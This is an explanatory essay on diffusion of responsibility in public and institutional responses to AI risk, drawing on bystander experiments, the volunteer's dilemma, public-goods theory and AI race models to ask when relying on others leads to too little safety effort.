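# Diffusion of responsibility in public and institutional responses to AI risk

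## What diffusion of responsibility means, and what would show it in the case of AI

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people or organisations to feel less obliged to act, and to do less, because others could act too. The term comes from social psychology. Darley and Latané used it in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) to explain why people who witness an emergency may fail to help when they know others are witnessing it too. With AI, the worry is that citizens, companies and governments each leave it to the others to make AI safe. Voters who assume that somebody is handling the problem may then see no need to press for oversight, meaning outside checks on AI companies backed by the power to demand changes.

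Several parties could act. Citizens use AI systems, live with the effects of other people's use, and vote. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose models. Deployers are organisations that use another company's AI system, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool or a bank that runs its customer service on a rented model. Legislators write the law, and regulators apply it with the powers and budgets legislators give them.

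"AI risk" covers harms of very different sizes. A chatbot might suggest a recipe containing nuts to someone cooking for a friend with an allergy, or a lawyer might paste a chatbot's output into a court filing without checking it. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports a public survey built around everyday failures like these. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and fraud to AI-enabled weapons and systems that pursue unintended goals. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for instance, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. The size of the harm affects who could prevent it. The cook can read the ingredients but can't remove a dangerous capability from a model before its release.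 Since diffusion requires at least two parties who could act, a finding about one risk may not carry over to another.

### The term and its uses

Darley and Latané gave three reasons why a witness among many might not help. The duty to help is shared among everyone present, and so is the blame for failing to help. A witness who cannot see what the others are doing may also assume that one of them has already called for help. These reasons often apply together, but they are distinct. Someone can feel fully responsible for helping and still do nothing because they believe an ambulance is on its way.

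Later writers have used the term more loosely. EBSCO's *Diffusion of responsibility* (2020), a reference entry, treats it as another name for the bystander effect. But the bystander effect is the tendency of individuals to help less when more people are present, and diffusion of responsibility is one explanation of it among others. In formal work on decision-making, *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) applies the term wherever two agents are responsible for the same outcome. In its example, fish die if two factories both pollute, but either factory could have saved them by holding back, so both are responsible. This definition does not depend on what the factory managers feel or expect. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the term for a different problem, that authorities may be unable to hold anyone accountable for a harmful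 decision made by an algorithm.

The psychological meaning is the useful one here because evidence can contradict it. It implies that some party does less than it would alone.

Interviews with 25 product managers, the people who oversee what goes into a software product and when it ships, provide a nearly pure case of diffusion of responsibility. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) found that some of them, usually at larger and more specialised companies, linked their own inaction on responsible AI to a belief that other teams were handling it. One described the many teams and layers of bureaucracy before a launch and concluded, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this." But engineers and ethicists in earlier studies had regarded product managers as the people who make such decisions, so each group may have been waiting for the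 other. Smith and colleagues also surveyed 303 people in product roles but did not report how many shared this belief.

### Four things that resemble it

Pluralistic ignorance sets in earlier than diffusion of responsibility, while people are still deciding whether anything is wrong. Each person privately worries but takes the others' calm as a sign that all is well. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior*, a psychology textbook, places pluralistic ignorance at the stage of defining the situation and diffusion at the later stage of taking responsibility. Engineers at a frontier developer, for example, might each be uneasy about a new model's test results, sit through a relaxed launch meeting, and conclude that the results must be acceptable. They would fail to act because they no longer believed there was a danger, not because they thought a colleague was dealing with it. The two problems also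 need different remedies. Learning how worried the others are would end pluralistic ignorance, but it could make diffusion worse, since each engineer would then know that many colleagues could raise the matter.

Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. Saeri and colleagues describe the position of an AI developer that slows down to invest in safety: it loses ground to competitors, while the gain in safety goes to society at large. This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all contributed but each does better by not contributing. A company in that position can accept that it has a duty, know that its rivals are neglecting theirs, and still hold back. To tell free riding from diffusion of responsibility, one can ask what the party would do on learning that nobody else was going to act. A party that had been relying on others would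 now have a reason to step in, while the company worried about its competitors would go on as before.

In practice, the motives behind diffusion of responsibility and free riding mix. The forum essay *Bystander Apathy* defines diffusion as everyone hoping that "someone else will be first to step up" and bear the burden, which is partly free riding. The volunteer's dilemma, a game in which one person's sacrifice is enough to help everyone, also has elements of both.

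A sensible division of labour also involves people doing less because others do more. A clinic that uses an AI tool to read scans does not repeat the manufacturer's safety tests if a competent regulator has already examined them, and it can rightly spend the time on patients. The arrangement fails when those left with a task cannot do it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes one such failure. Regulators expect the organisation that uses an AI system to manage its risks, but that organisation may not know what the risks are. Its suppliers may keep the information confidential or may not have noticed the risk they created, or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' components interact. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) draws on earlier interviews with engineers to add that people who build modular systems tend to take responsibility only for the component they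 control. As a result, there may be no one who takes responsibility for a harm that arises between components.

Shifting blame happens after the harm. Suppose a chatbot gives a customer dangerous medical advice. The deployer blames the developer's model, the developer blames the deployer's instructions, and both blame the customer for ignoring a warning. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes AI supply chains as a "nobody's fault" environment for this reason. Observers also shift blame. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a human user less harshly when the scenario included a developer, while their judgments of the AI barely changed. Neither observation shows whether anyone took less care beforehand. Shifting blame may reduce care, since *The three main doctrines on the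 future of AI* argues that developers who expect to escape punishment lose a reason for caution. But a developer could lose that reason even if nobody else could prevent the harm, so this is a weakened incentive rather than reliance on somebody else.

### Blame, duty and expectation

Much of the evidence on AI comes from questions about who is "responsible", and the word can express three different judgments. It can mean blame for a past harm, a duty to prevent a future one, or an expectation about what another party will in fact do, which need not involve any moral judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) makes a distinction similar to the one between blame and duty. It separates backward-looking responsibility, which concerns who caused a harm and deserves blame for it, from forward-looking responsibility, which concerns who should repair the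 harm and stop it from recurring. "The ministry was to blame for the faulty benefits algorithm", "the ministry ought to test such algorithms" and "the ministry will test the next one" are separate claims, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the other two.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, found that ordinary people treat blame and duty differently. In two experiments with 200 participants each, they described bail decisions that either a human or an AI system had advised on or made. They asked separately about eight meanings of responsibility. The answers formed two clusters, one of duty-like meanings such as task, authority and obligation, and the other of blame, praise, liability and causation. Participants assigned more duty-like responsibility to humans than to AI systems, but blamed the two about equally. The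 answers to a single question about who was responsible would have depended on which meaning each participant had in mind.

The judgments also depend on each other. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, breaks blame down into whether a party caused the harm, intended it, should have prevented it and could have prevented it with reasonable effort. A juror who follows that scheme has to decide whether the party had a duty to prevent the harm before deciding whether it is to blame.

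A poll that asks "Who is responsible for AI safety?" may therefore measure any of the three. One respondent remembers a scandal and names the company involved. Another names the government because he thinks prevention ought to be its job. A third also names the government, but because she assumes it already has inspectors at work. Better wording only partly solves this problem. Li and colleagues asked who should address the potential harms of generative AI, which is a question about duty. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for a single responsibility rating that combined a party's obligation to act, its capability to act and its causal influence on the harm. A high score could reflect any of these, and none of them is a forecast that the party will act.

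Which party people hold most responsible can also depend on the question they are asked. Li and colleagues summarise two earlier studies. In one, people mostly blamed an algorithm's developers or users for the harm it did. In the other, Americans assigned more responsibility for governing AI to governments and individuals than to corporations. The studies differed in more than the wording of their questions, so the contrast is at most weak evidence that the question made the difference.

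The gap between who people think should act and who they expect will act matters most for diffusion. Two citizens may both tell a pollster that the government is responsible for managing AI risk. One believes that officials are already doing so and turns to other concerns, which lowers the demand for oversight. The other believes that officials are neglecting their duty and joins a campaign, which raises that demand.

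### A test in four steps

Harmful diffusion of responsibility requires four things to be true together:

1. Assignment: a party holds that the duty to deal with a risk belongs, wholly or partly, to another party.
2. Expectation: it believes that the other party will in fact act.
3. Reduced effort: it does less for that reason.
4. Shortfall: too little gets done overall.

Opinion surveys can establish assignment if they include a question about who should act. Establishing expectation requires a question about the future, such as how likely the government is to require safety tests within two years. Questions about trust come close to measuring expectation, but a person can trust a regulator's honesty while doubting that it has the staff or legal power to act.

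Reduced effort is harder to establish because it is a claim about cause. People who expect regulators to act may do little about AI because they have never worried about it. Researchers can separate the two explanations with an experiment in which they tell a random half of the participants that another party is already acting, then compare how willing each half is to sign a petition or support a law. Asking people for their reasons is a weaker method. Darley and Latané's subjects said that the presence of others had not affected their behaviour, although the experiment showed that it had. People could also say they relied on others when they had a different reason. Smith and colleagues heard from product managers that promotions depend on shipping products, and a manager who stayed silent to protect a launch date may prefer to say that he trusted another team. Game theory can show when doing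 less would be rational, given what each party stands to gain and lose, but not whether anyone behaves that way.

Finding a shortfall requires comparing what companies and governments do with a standard of what would be enough. People disagree about that standard, more so for catastrophic risks than for faulty recipes. Less effort from each person does not necessarily produce a shortfall. If each of *n* people acts independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. In Darley and Latané's experiment, 85% of those who thought they were the only witness reported the emergency before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Yet five people who each have an independent 31% chance of reporting it give the victim about an 84% chance of help, though that help tends to come later.

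This arithmetic is reassuring only where one act is enough, as when a single employee's warning stops a dangerous release. Some AI risks can be avoided only if every developer takes care. If five developers each independently take a necessary precaution with probability 0.9, the chance that all five take it is 0.9^5, or about 59%, and even a small reduction in each developer's effort lowers that chance noticeably.

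Many everyday situations meet the first three conditions and do no harm. Airline passengers hold that safety is the job of manufacturers, airlines and aviation authorities, and expect them to do it, so they do not inspect the engines. Patients treat medicines in much the same way. Saeri and colleagues also compare AI with aviation and pharmaceuticals. In all three, they write, the public is the most vulnerable party, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators carry the main responsibility for prevention. They argue that this arrangement works in other safety-critical industries because of a combination of mandatory standards, enforcement, liability and a public that tolerates little risk. They judged comparable mechanisms for AI to be "nascent or absent".

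Relying on others is therefore dangerous only when they do too little. A passenger's inattention to aviation safety does little harm because the aviation authority already exists and keeps working regardless. Where no such authority exists yet, legislators may need pressure from voters before they create one, and a citizen who wrongly believes that inspectors are already at work has no reason to apply that pressure.

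## What game theory predicts when several parties could act

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It can show when a self-interested party would leave AI safety to others, and how much the number of parties matters. The answer depends on the task, because expecting others to act affects a party's incentives differently when the task is reporting a dangerous flaw, developing models carefully or pressing a government for oversight.

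### When one volunteer is enough

Suppose five engineers at a frontier developer have noticed the same dangerous flaw in a model that is about to go on sale. All five want the release stopped, and one report would be enough to stop it. But whoever reports the flaw will make enemies in the product team, and none of the engineers knows what the others will do. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analysed such situations as a game. It linked the outcome in which everyone holds back, and everyone loses, to Darley and Latané's diffusion of responsibility.

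Let *N* be the number of players, *b* the benefit each of them gets if at least one acts, and *c* the cost to anyone who acts, with *c* smaller than *b*. A player who acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. A player who abstains gets *b* if somebody else acts and nothing if nobody does. Acting is therefore better if everyone else abstains, and abstaining is better otherwise.

The group would do best if exactly one engineer reported the flaw, but engineers who have not spoken to each other cannot settle who that should be. The standard solution therefore assumes that they all behave alike and that each abstains with the same probability *q*. Players will leave the choice to chance only if acting and abstaining pay equally well:

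*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1))

The right-hand side is the benefit multiplied by the chance that at least one of the other *N* − 1 players acts. Rearranging gives *q*^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*, so each player abstains with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)). The chance that all *N* abstain is *q*^*N*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)). If acting costs a fifth of the benefit, the results are:

| Players | Chance that a given player acts | Chance that nobody acts |
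|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 50 | 3% | 19% |

So a flaw that fifty people have noticed is more likely to go unreported than one that only two have noticed. But in this equilibrium, the chance that all the *other* players abstain is always *c*/*b*, here 20%, however many there are, so the chance that nobody acts can never exceed 20%.

Beyond a handful of players, the cost of acting matters more than the size of the group. Cutting the group from fifty to five lowers the chance that nobody acts from 19% to 13%. Keeping all fifty but cutting the cost to a twentieth of the benefit, perhaps with an anonymous reporting channel, lowers it to about 5%. A company could also make reporting one named person's job, so that nobody has to guess whether someone else will do it. Inviting volunteers and then choosing one of them to do the work is of limited help. *Single-payer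 Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) showed that the chance of nobody coming forward still rises with the size of the group under this arrangement.

### How people play the game

In laboratory experiments, individuals often volunteer less in larger groups, roughly as the theory predicts, but those groups do much better than it predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that people volunteered less often as groups grew, yet groups without any volunteer became rarer. *Application*, a re-analysis of their data, fits a model in which players usually, but not always, choose the better-paying option. In that model, the volunteering rate falls from 67% in pairs to 20% in groups of twelve, which implies that nobody volunteers in 11% of pairs and 7% of groups of twelve. The equilibrium for the experiment's payoffs would give 6% and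 22%. In groups of twelve, each person is slightly more willing to volunteer than the equilibrium predicts, and across twelve people that makes it more likely that at least one will.

The gap is wider still in very large groups. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia each decided once whether to volunteer. One volunteer was enough to earn everyone in the group €10, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. In a group of about 100 at the lower cost, the equilibrium volunteering rate is below 1%, but 21% volunteered. All sixteen groups of fifteen or more had at least one volunteer. The failures were in groups of three, of which 67% had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. The large groups did duplicate effort, however. In the group of about 100, some twenty people each gave up €5 when one volunteer would have been enough.

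Neither experiment shows why people held back. They might have felt less responsible, or felt responsible but hoped somebody else would go first. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, Campos-Mercade (2020) tried to separate these explanations with an experiment in which delay mattered. A "victim" started with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander gave up 4 points to stop the loss. Each bystander chose in advance how long to wait before stepping in.

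| Bystanders | Bystanders who helped at once | Bystanders who chose never to help | Victims who got help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 18% | 29% | 93% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% | 98% |

The presence of others mostly made people wait before helping, and few stopped helping altogether. Campos-Mercade concludes that they still accepted responsibility but hoped that someone else would pay. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a weaker sense of duty might also make a person willing to help only as a last resort, and the experiment recorded choices rather than feelings. Victims did better in larger groups because about 30% of participants never helped, and a group of four was unlikely to consist entirely of such people.

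If these results carry over to AI, a flaw that a hundred outside researchers can see will probably get reported, though perhaps late and many times over. The more worrying case is a test result that only three employees have seen. The results may not carry over, however, because the participants risked only a few euros, while an employee who tries to delay a launch may be risking a career.

### When many must contribute, or everyone must

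Political pressure works differently, because one letter to a legislator does not produce a law. Better oversight of AI would be a public good, meaning that everyone would benefit from it whether or not they helped bring it about. In the classic account of such cases, *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not work for a public good, even if they all want it, unless someone compels them or gives them a separate reward for helping.

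Suppose, for example, that a law on AI testing would be worth $1,000 to each of ten million citizens, and that one letter raises its chance of passing by one in a million. The letter is worth $10,000 to the citizens together but only a tenth of a cent to the person who writes it. If writing it takes $5 worth of time, a self-interested citizen won't write, even if she learns that nobody else is writing, because her letter would still achieve almost nothing. In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, an engineer who learned that none of her colleagues would report the flaw would report it herself.

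Olson's citizen therefore free rides without relying on anyone. Olson's remedy is a "selective incentive", a reward only for those who contribute or a penalty only for those who don't. He argued that large lobbies get their members as a by-product of other activities. A professional association that already provides services to its members, for instance, could lobby for AI oversight without recruiting anyone for that purpose. Olson thought his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic groups, so it may be a poor fit for people who campaign on AI risk out of concern for strangers or later generations.

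Olson's account and the volunteer's dilemma differ in how individual efforts combine, which is the central topic of Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer added a best-shot rule, under which only the largest single effort counts, and a weakest-link rule, under which only the smallest does. A method for detecting deception in AI models would follow the best-shot rule if every company could copy it once one laboratory had found it. Protection against a dangerous capability may follow the weakest-link rule, since it could fail as soon as one developer releases a model without safeguards.

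Hirshleifer found that the shortfall tends to be worse under the best-shot rule than under the ordinary sum, and much milder under the weakest-link rule. Everyone except the leader can stop work at no loss when only the best effort counts. Under the weakest-link rule, the worst effort determines the result, so anyone who drops below the others lowers it for all, including themselves. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this ranking in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*.

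The weakest-link rule also reverses the effect of expecting others to act. Suppose that a precaution costs each of five developers 2 units and brings each of them 10 if all five take it, but nothing if even one doesn't. Taking it is then worthwhile only if the chance that all four others take it is above 20%, so a developer has more reason to take the precaution the more it trusts its rivals to do the same. The remedy is to assure developers that the others are taking it, for example through a common standard with inspections whose results they can all see. The same assurance could backfire in the volunteer's dilemma, where each party has less reason to act if it expects others to.

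Practical help for the least careful developer would also strengthen the weakest link. But *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that some safety measures require or advance powerful capabilities. Sharing those measures could therefore spread the capabilities that made the developer dangerous.

### A race between developers

Hirshleifer's encouraging result for weakest-link goods depends on the careless party gaining nothing from its carelessness except the effort it saves. A developer that skips safety tests may also reach the market first. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two companies that face this temptation.

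In every round, each company develops either safely or unsafely. Safe development costs money and moves the company forward one step. Unsafe development avoids that cost and moves the company forward *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The company that finishes first wins a prize much larger than anything it earned along the way, and companies that finish together share it. A company that has developed unsafely has a probability *r* of suffering a disaster and losing all its gains. Han and colleagues assume companies tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more.

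If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, two unsafe companies reach the prize sooner than two safe ones. The extra speed outweighs the risk of disaster, *r*, as long as 1.5 × (1 − *r*) is greater than 1, which means a risk below about 33%. Above that level, both companies would be better off if both were safe. But an unsafe company racing against a safe one takes the entire prize if it escapes disaster, and this incentive keeps unsafe development dominant until the risk reaches about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the companies' private incentives therefore lead to an outcome that is worse for both.

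When the risk is below two-thirds, each company does better by developing unsafely, whatever its rival does. Neither company is counting on the other to be careful, so this is a collective action problem rather than diffusion of responsibility.

Han and colleagues then let the companies promise each other to develop safely. The promise takes effect only if both agree. If one company breaks it, either its rival or an outside institution slows the offender down, and a rival that does so also loses some speed. Where unsafe development was harmful, it was less common with these promises than with punishment alone. At low levels of risk, where the model treats unsafe development as desirable, companies could avoid punishment by declining to promise.

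In the model, the most successful strategy at intermediate risk was to develop safely with a partner that had also promised to do so, develop unsafely with one that had not, and punish any breach. A company that refuses to promise gains no head start against such a rival, because the rival will also develop unsafely. The result does not support promises without penalties, so actual agreements between AI companies have to be judged by whether anyone can detect and punish a breach. But even with penalties, some companies in the model promised and then cheated when punishment slowed the punisher about as much as the offender.

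One especially doubtful assumption in this model is that a disaster destroys the gains of the company that took the risk and harms nobody else. This is why a 30% chance of disaster can be acceptable in the model in exchange for faster development. If the disaster also injured the public, society would want safe development even when the risk was much lower. The companies' incentives would stay the same, so self-interest would lead to the wrong result across a wider range of risk levels than Han and colleagues calculated.

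*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a similar game, racing in pairs. In exploratory analysis, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The preregistered predictions failed, as neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor a participant's general attitude to risk made a clear difference. If the exploratory pattern holds up, carelessness spreads through imitation and fear of losing, the reverse of the volunteer's dilemma, where people relax when others are careful.

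The real race also has more than two companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for larger groups, in which all the companies share one market of fixed size. With its figures, a safe company whose rivals are all safe earns 1 unit a round in a race of two but loses 0.2 in a race of five, because its share of the market no longer covers the cost of safety. More competitors can therefore make safety harder to afford even if nobody's sense of responsibility changes. Pham and colleagues had language models play the game in groups of three to five and found no consistent effect of group size. Some of the models were poor at tracking the state of the race and calculating payoffs, so their play is weak evidence about companies.

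### Power, law, talk and doubt

The simplest versions of these games give every player the same costs and benefits. When players differ, as real parties do, the volunteer's dilemma has an equilibrium in which the player with the higher cost acts more often. Suppose that acting would cost a large company a tenth of the benefit and a small company half of it. Each is indifferent between acting and abstaining only if the small company acts 90% of the time and the large one 50%. *Cooperation in an asymmetric volunteer's dilemma game* reports that people's behavior appeared to contradict this prediction. The results agreed better with the idea that players settle on a solution that stands out, such as leaving the task to the player best placed to do it. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018), in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, also see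 inequality between players as a way to overcome the problem.

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from a public good to pay for all of it alone. He conceded that the members of such a group might each hold back in the mistaken belief that another would pay, but he doubted that they would keep making this mistake forever. Eventual correction offers little reassurance when a single failure could be catastrophic. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may form a privileged group for AI safety, setting standards in their own interest that also protect everyone else. They add that great powers acting without coordination could intensify the race, and that shared responsibility for safety must not dilute the accountability of the leading developers and states.

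A legal duty can remove the dilemma for the person who bears it. If a named safety officer would lose more from the fine for staying silent than from speaking up, she does best to report the flaw whatever she expects her colleagues to do. Communication can also help. Unlike Campos-Mercade's participants, who could not communicate, five engineers who talk to each other can agree on who will make the report.

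The basic game assumes that the danger is certain, and doubt about it makes a report less likely. The burden of reporting for each of the five engineers equals a fifth of the benefit. If each of them thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the flaw is dangerous, the expected benefit of a report falls to a quarter of what it was, so the burden rises from 20% of the benefit to 80%. The chance that nobody reports the flaw rises from 13% to 76%, a far larger increase than adding any number of engineers could cause. If they think the chance of danger is below one in five, the burden outweighs the expected benefit, and even an engineer who knew that she was the only witness would stay silent.

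## Bystander experiments and the argument drawn from them about AI

Two experiments from 1968 put people in positions like those of the five engineers. In the seizure experiment, the emergency was obvious, but the witnesses could not see one another. In the smoke-room experiment, the witnesses sat together and could not tell whether anything was wrong. In both, people were less likely to act when they believed there were other witnesses. Writers on AI have emphasized the smoke-room experiment more, because people who calmly ignore smoke seem to resemble a society that calmly ignores a dangerous technology. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on details that retellings tend to omit.

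### The seizure experiment

Darley and Latané recruited 72 students at New York University and seated each of them alone in a small room, supposedly to discuss the personal problems of college life over an intercom. The microphones came on one at a time, for about two minutes each. The experimenter promised not to listen and said this would spare the students embarrassment, but he did it to remove the one person who would obviously have been responsible for helping if anything went wrong.

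Every voice except the student's was a recording. The first speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn, he began to stammer, asked for help, said he was going to die, choked and fell silent. The student could not talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing. The number of recorded voices determined how many other witnesses she thought there were. The researchers timed how long she took to leave her room for help, and ended the session after six minutes.

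| Witnesses, including the student | Students tested | Went for help before the fit ended | Average time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

These percentages count only the students who went for help before the victim's voice cut out. By the end of the session, all the students who thought they were the only witness had gone for help, as had 62% of those who thought there were five witnesses. The two measures are easy to confuse, especially since 62% appears in both. Like the forum essay, a psychology textbook's page called *Bystander Apathy* gives 31% as the share of the largest group who responded to the calls for help, although 62% eventually did.

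The groups were small, since the 85% is eleven of thirteen students and the 31% is four of thirteen, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. Some students may also have seen through the deception. On a checklist they filled in after learning the truth, 20 of 65 ticked "I thought it must be some sort of fake". But the groups did not differ significantly in what they ticked, so suspicion does not explain why the students with more company were slower.

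The calm of the other witnesses cannot explain the reduced effort either, because nobody could observe them. Believing that other witnesses existed was enough to reduce effort. The experiment is therefore good evidence for reduced effort, the third step in the test for harmful diffusion, but weaker evidence about the reason for it. Darley and Latané suggested that the students were torn, because they would feel guilt and shame if they stayed put but might look foolish or ruin the experiment if they left. In their account, the belief that there were other witnesses reduced the guilt and shame of staying put but did not make leaving any less risky.

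The students who never went for help were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms when the experimenter came in, and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help. A questionnaire about how far each student accepted social responsibility did not predict who would help, or how fast. People can therefore be worried and still undecided about acting, so the widespread worry about AI that pollsters found in 2026 is compatible with diffusion of responsibility.

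In one variation, five students heard the only other witness introduce himself as a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital's emergency wards. All five went for help, about as fast as the others, which is unexpected if people leave a task to whoever is best qualified. Darley and Latané's explanation was that getting help took no medical skill, since anybody can report an emergency. Five students are too few to settle the matter, but the explanation suggests that people may defer to experts more readily when a task seems to need expertise, as much of the work of making AI safe does.

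### The smoke-filled room

In the smoke-room experiment, students were filling in a questionnaire when smoke began to enter the room. The forum essay *Bystander Apathy* reports that 75% of students who were alone left to report the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. The researchers also tested eight groups of three students with no actors, and somebody reported the smoke in only three of the groups (38%).

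If three people had each acted as a lone student did, with a 75% chance of reporting, at least one would have reported about 98% of the time. Someone reported in only three of the eight groups, as if each member had only a 15% chance of doing so. Eight groups are too few to measure the failure rate precisely, but five failures would be very unlikely if the true rate were 2%.

The explanations given afterwards by the students who stayed in the room suggest a cause other than diffusion of responsibility. Grace (2021), in an essay on the website AI Impacts, quotes Latané and Darley's report that these students had decided there was no fire. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two students from different groups thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all said they had paid little or no attention to the other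 people in the room.

This fits pluralistic ignorance, since each student saw two calm faces and showed a calm face to the other two. The students in the seizure experiment, by contrast, mostly knew what they were hearing. Several said "My God, he's having a fit" into microphones they thought were off.

### How large the effect is and when it shrinks

Later experiments confirmed that people help less when others are present, though the average difference is moderate. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from studies published from the 1960s to 2010, with more than 7,700 participants in total. The presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations on average. If willingness to help followed a bell curve, about 64% of people on their own would be more willing to help than the average person with others present, compared with 50% if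 there were no effect.

The bystander effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous, when an attacker was present and when helping meant risking physical harm. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, summarised by the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, but only 6% of those who had company did. When he was a large brute, the figures were 44% and 40%.

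Fischer and colleagues explain this by how people recognise an emergency. People identify dangerous emergencies as real more quickly and easily, and seeing them causes agitation, which makes people help more. On this explanation, the size of a danger increases helping only so far as it makes the danger clear. The enormous size of some AI risks therefore does not imply that bystander effects must be weak for AI, because a forecast about what a future model might do is much more open to interpretation than the sight of a large man attacking a woman.

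Fischer and colleagues also found that other bystanders can make helping easier by offering physical support. The bystander effect was smaller when the bystanders knew one another, and when they were real participants rather than actors told to do nothing. The 10% figure from the smoke-room experiment came from students sitting with such actors, so it probably exaggerates how much ordinary company discourages people from responding.

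### Kitty Genovese and 219 street conflicts

Darley and Latané began their research because of the fatal stabbing of Kitty Genovese in Queens, New York, in March 1964. Two weeks later the *New York Times* reported that 38 respectable citizens had watched for more than half an hour and that none of them had telephoned the police during the attack. The seizure paper opens with this story, which has since been the standard example of bystanders doing nothing.

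Much of the story of the 38 witnesses was wrong, and no one has ever produced a list of them. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, compared the story with the trial transcripts and other legal documents. Of the five neighbours who testified about the attack, three had seen Genovese and her attacker together, and none reported seeing the stabbing. One of them had shouted and scared the man off. Genovese then got up and walked unsteadily round the corner of the building, where they could no longer see her. The man came back and killed her in a stairwell that none of the trial witnesses could see into. Several residents later said that people had called the police after the first attack.

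The *New York Times* has since corrected the story in the killer's obituary, where its reporter Robert McFadden wrote that the portrayal of 38 witnesses as fully aware and unresponsive "was erroneous" (quoted in Poynter, 2016). He wrote that two people did call the police and that a 70-year-old neighbour held the dying woman until officers arrived. The old version has persisted. All ten of the popular textbooks that Manning and colleagues examined told it, and Barleben and O’Mahony still ask why "nobody came to help her" in their textbook chapter *Bystander Effect*.

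The correction does not clear every neighbour. A prosecutor in the case believed that many people had heard the screams, and he said that two witnesses had behaved so badly that he kept them away from the jury. Manning and colleagues also stress that the experimental findings do not depend on what happened in Queens. But the correction removes the best-known example of a crowd in which everybody failed to help, and the experiments do not provide another on that scale.

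Surveillance footage gives a better idea of what crowds do. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied recordings of 219 public conflicts, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence, in the centres of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them. On average, almost four of the 16 bystanders present stepped in. The intervention rate did not differ detectably between the cities, although people regard Cape Town as much less safe than the other two.

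Larger crowds were more likely to include someone who helped. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by 1.1. Starting from odds of ten to one, about the study's average, ten more bystanders would raise the odds to roughly 26 to one, and the chance of help from 91% to 96%.

The study has limits that matter for any comparison with AI. The 91% figure counts any attempt to intervene, even a calming gesture, whether or not it ended the conflict. The researchers treated everyone except the two original opponents as a bystander, so some who intervened may have been the opponents' friends. Many recordings came from streets full of bars, where alcohol may have changed how people judged the risk. The researchers did not assign crowd sizes at random, so something else about busy streets might explain why help was more common there. Earlier studies that relied on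 police files or on observers in bars found intervention rates from 11% to 74%, but Philpot and colleagues think those methods missed many interventions.

### When a crowd helps more although each person helps less

Philpot and colleagues point out that their results do not contradict the bystander effect. They measured whether a victim gets help from anyone, while the experiments mostly measured whether one particular person helps. The two can move in opposite directions, and a simple formula shows when they do. Suppose that a lone witness helps with probability *p*. If *n* witnesses make up their minds independently, the victim is equally well off with all of them as with one when each helps with probability

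1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*)

If each bystander's willingness to help falls below this level, the victim is worse off with a group than with a single bystander. Above it, the victim is better off with the group, even though each member is less likely to help than they would be alone.

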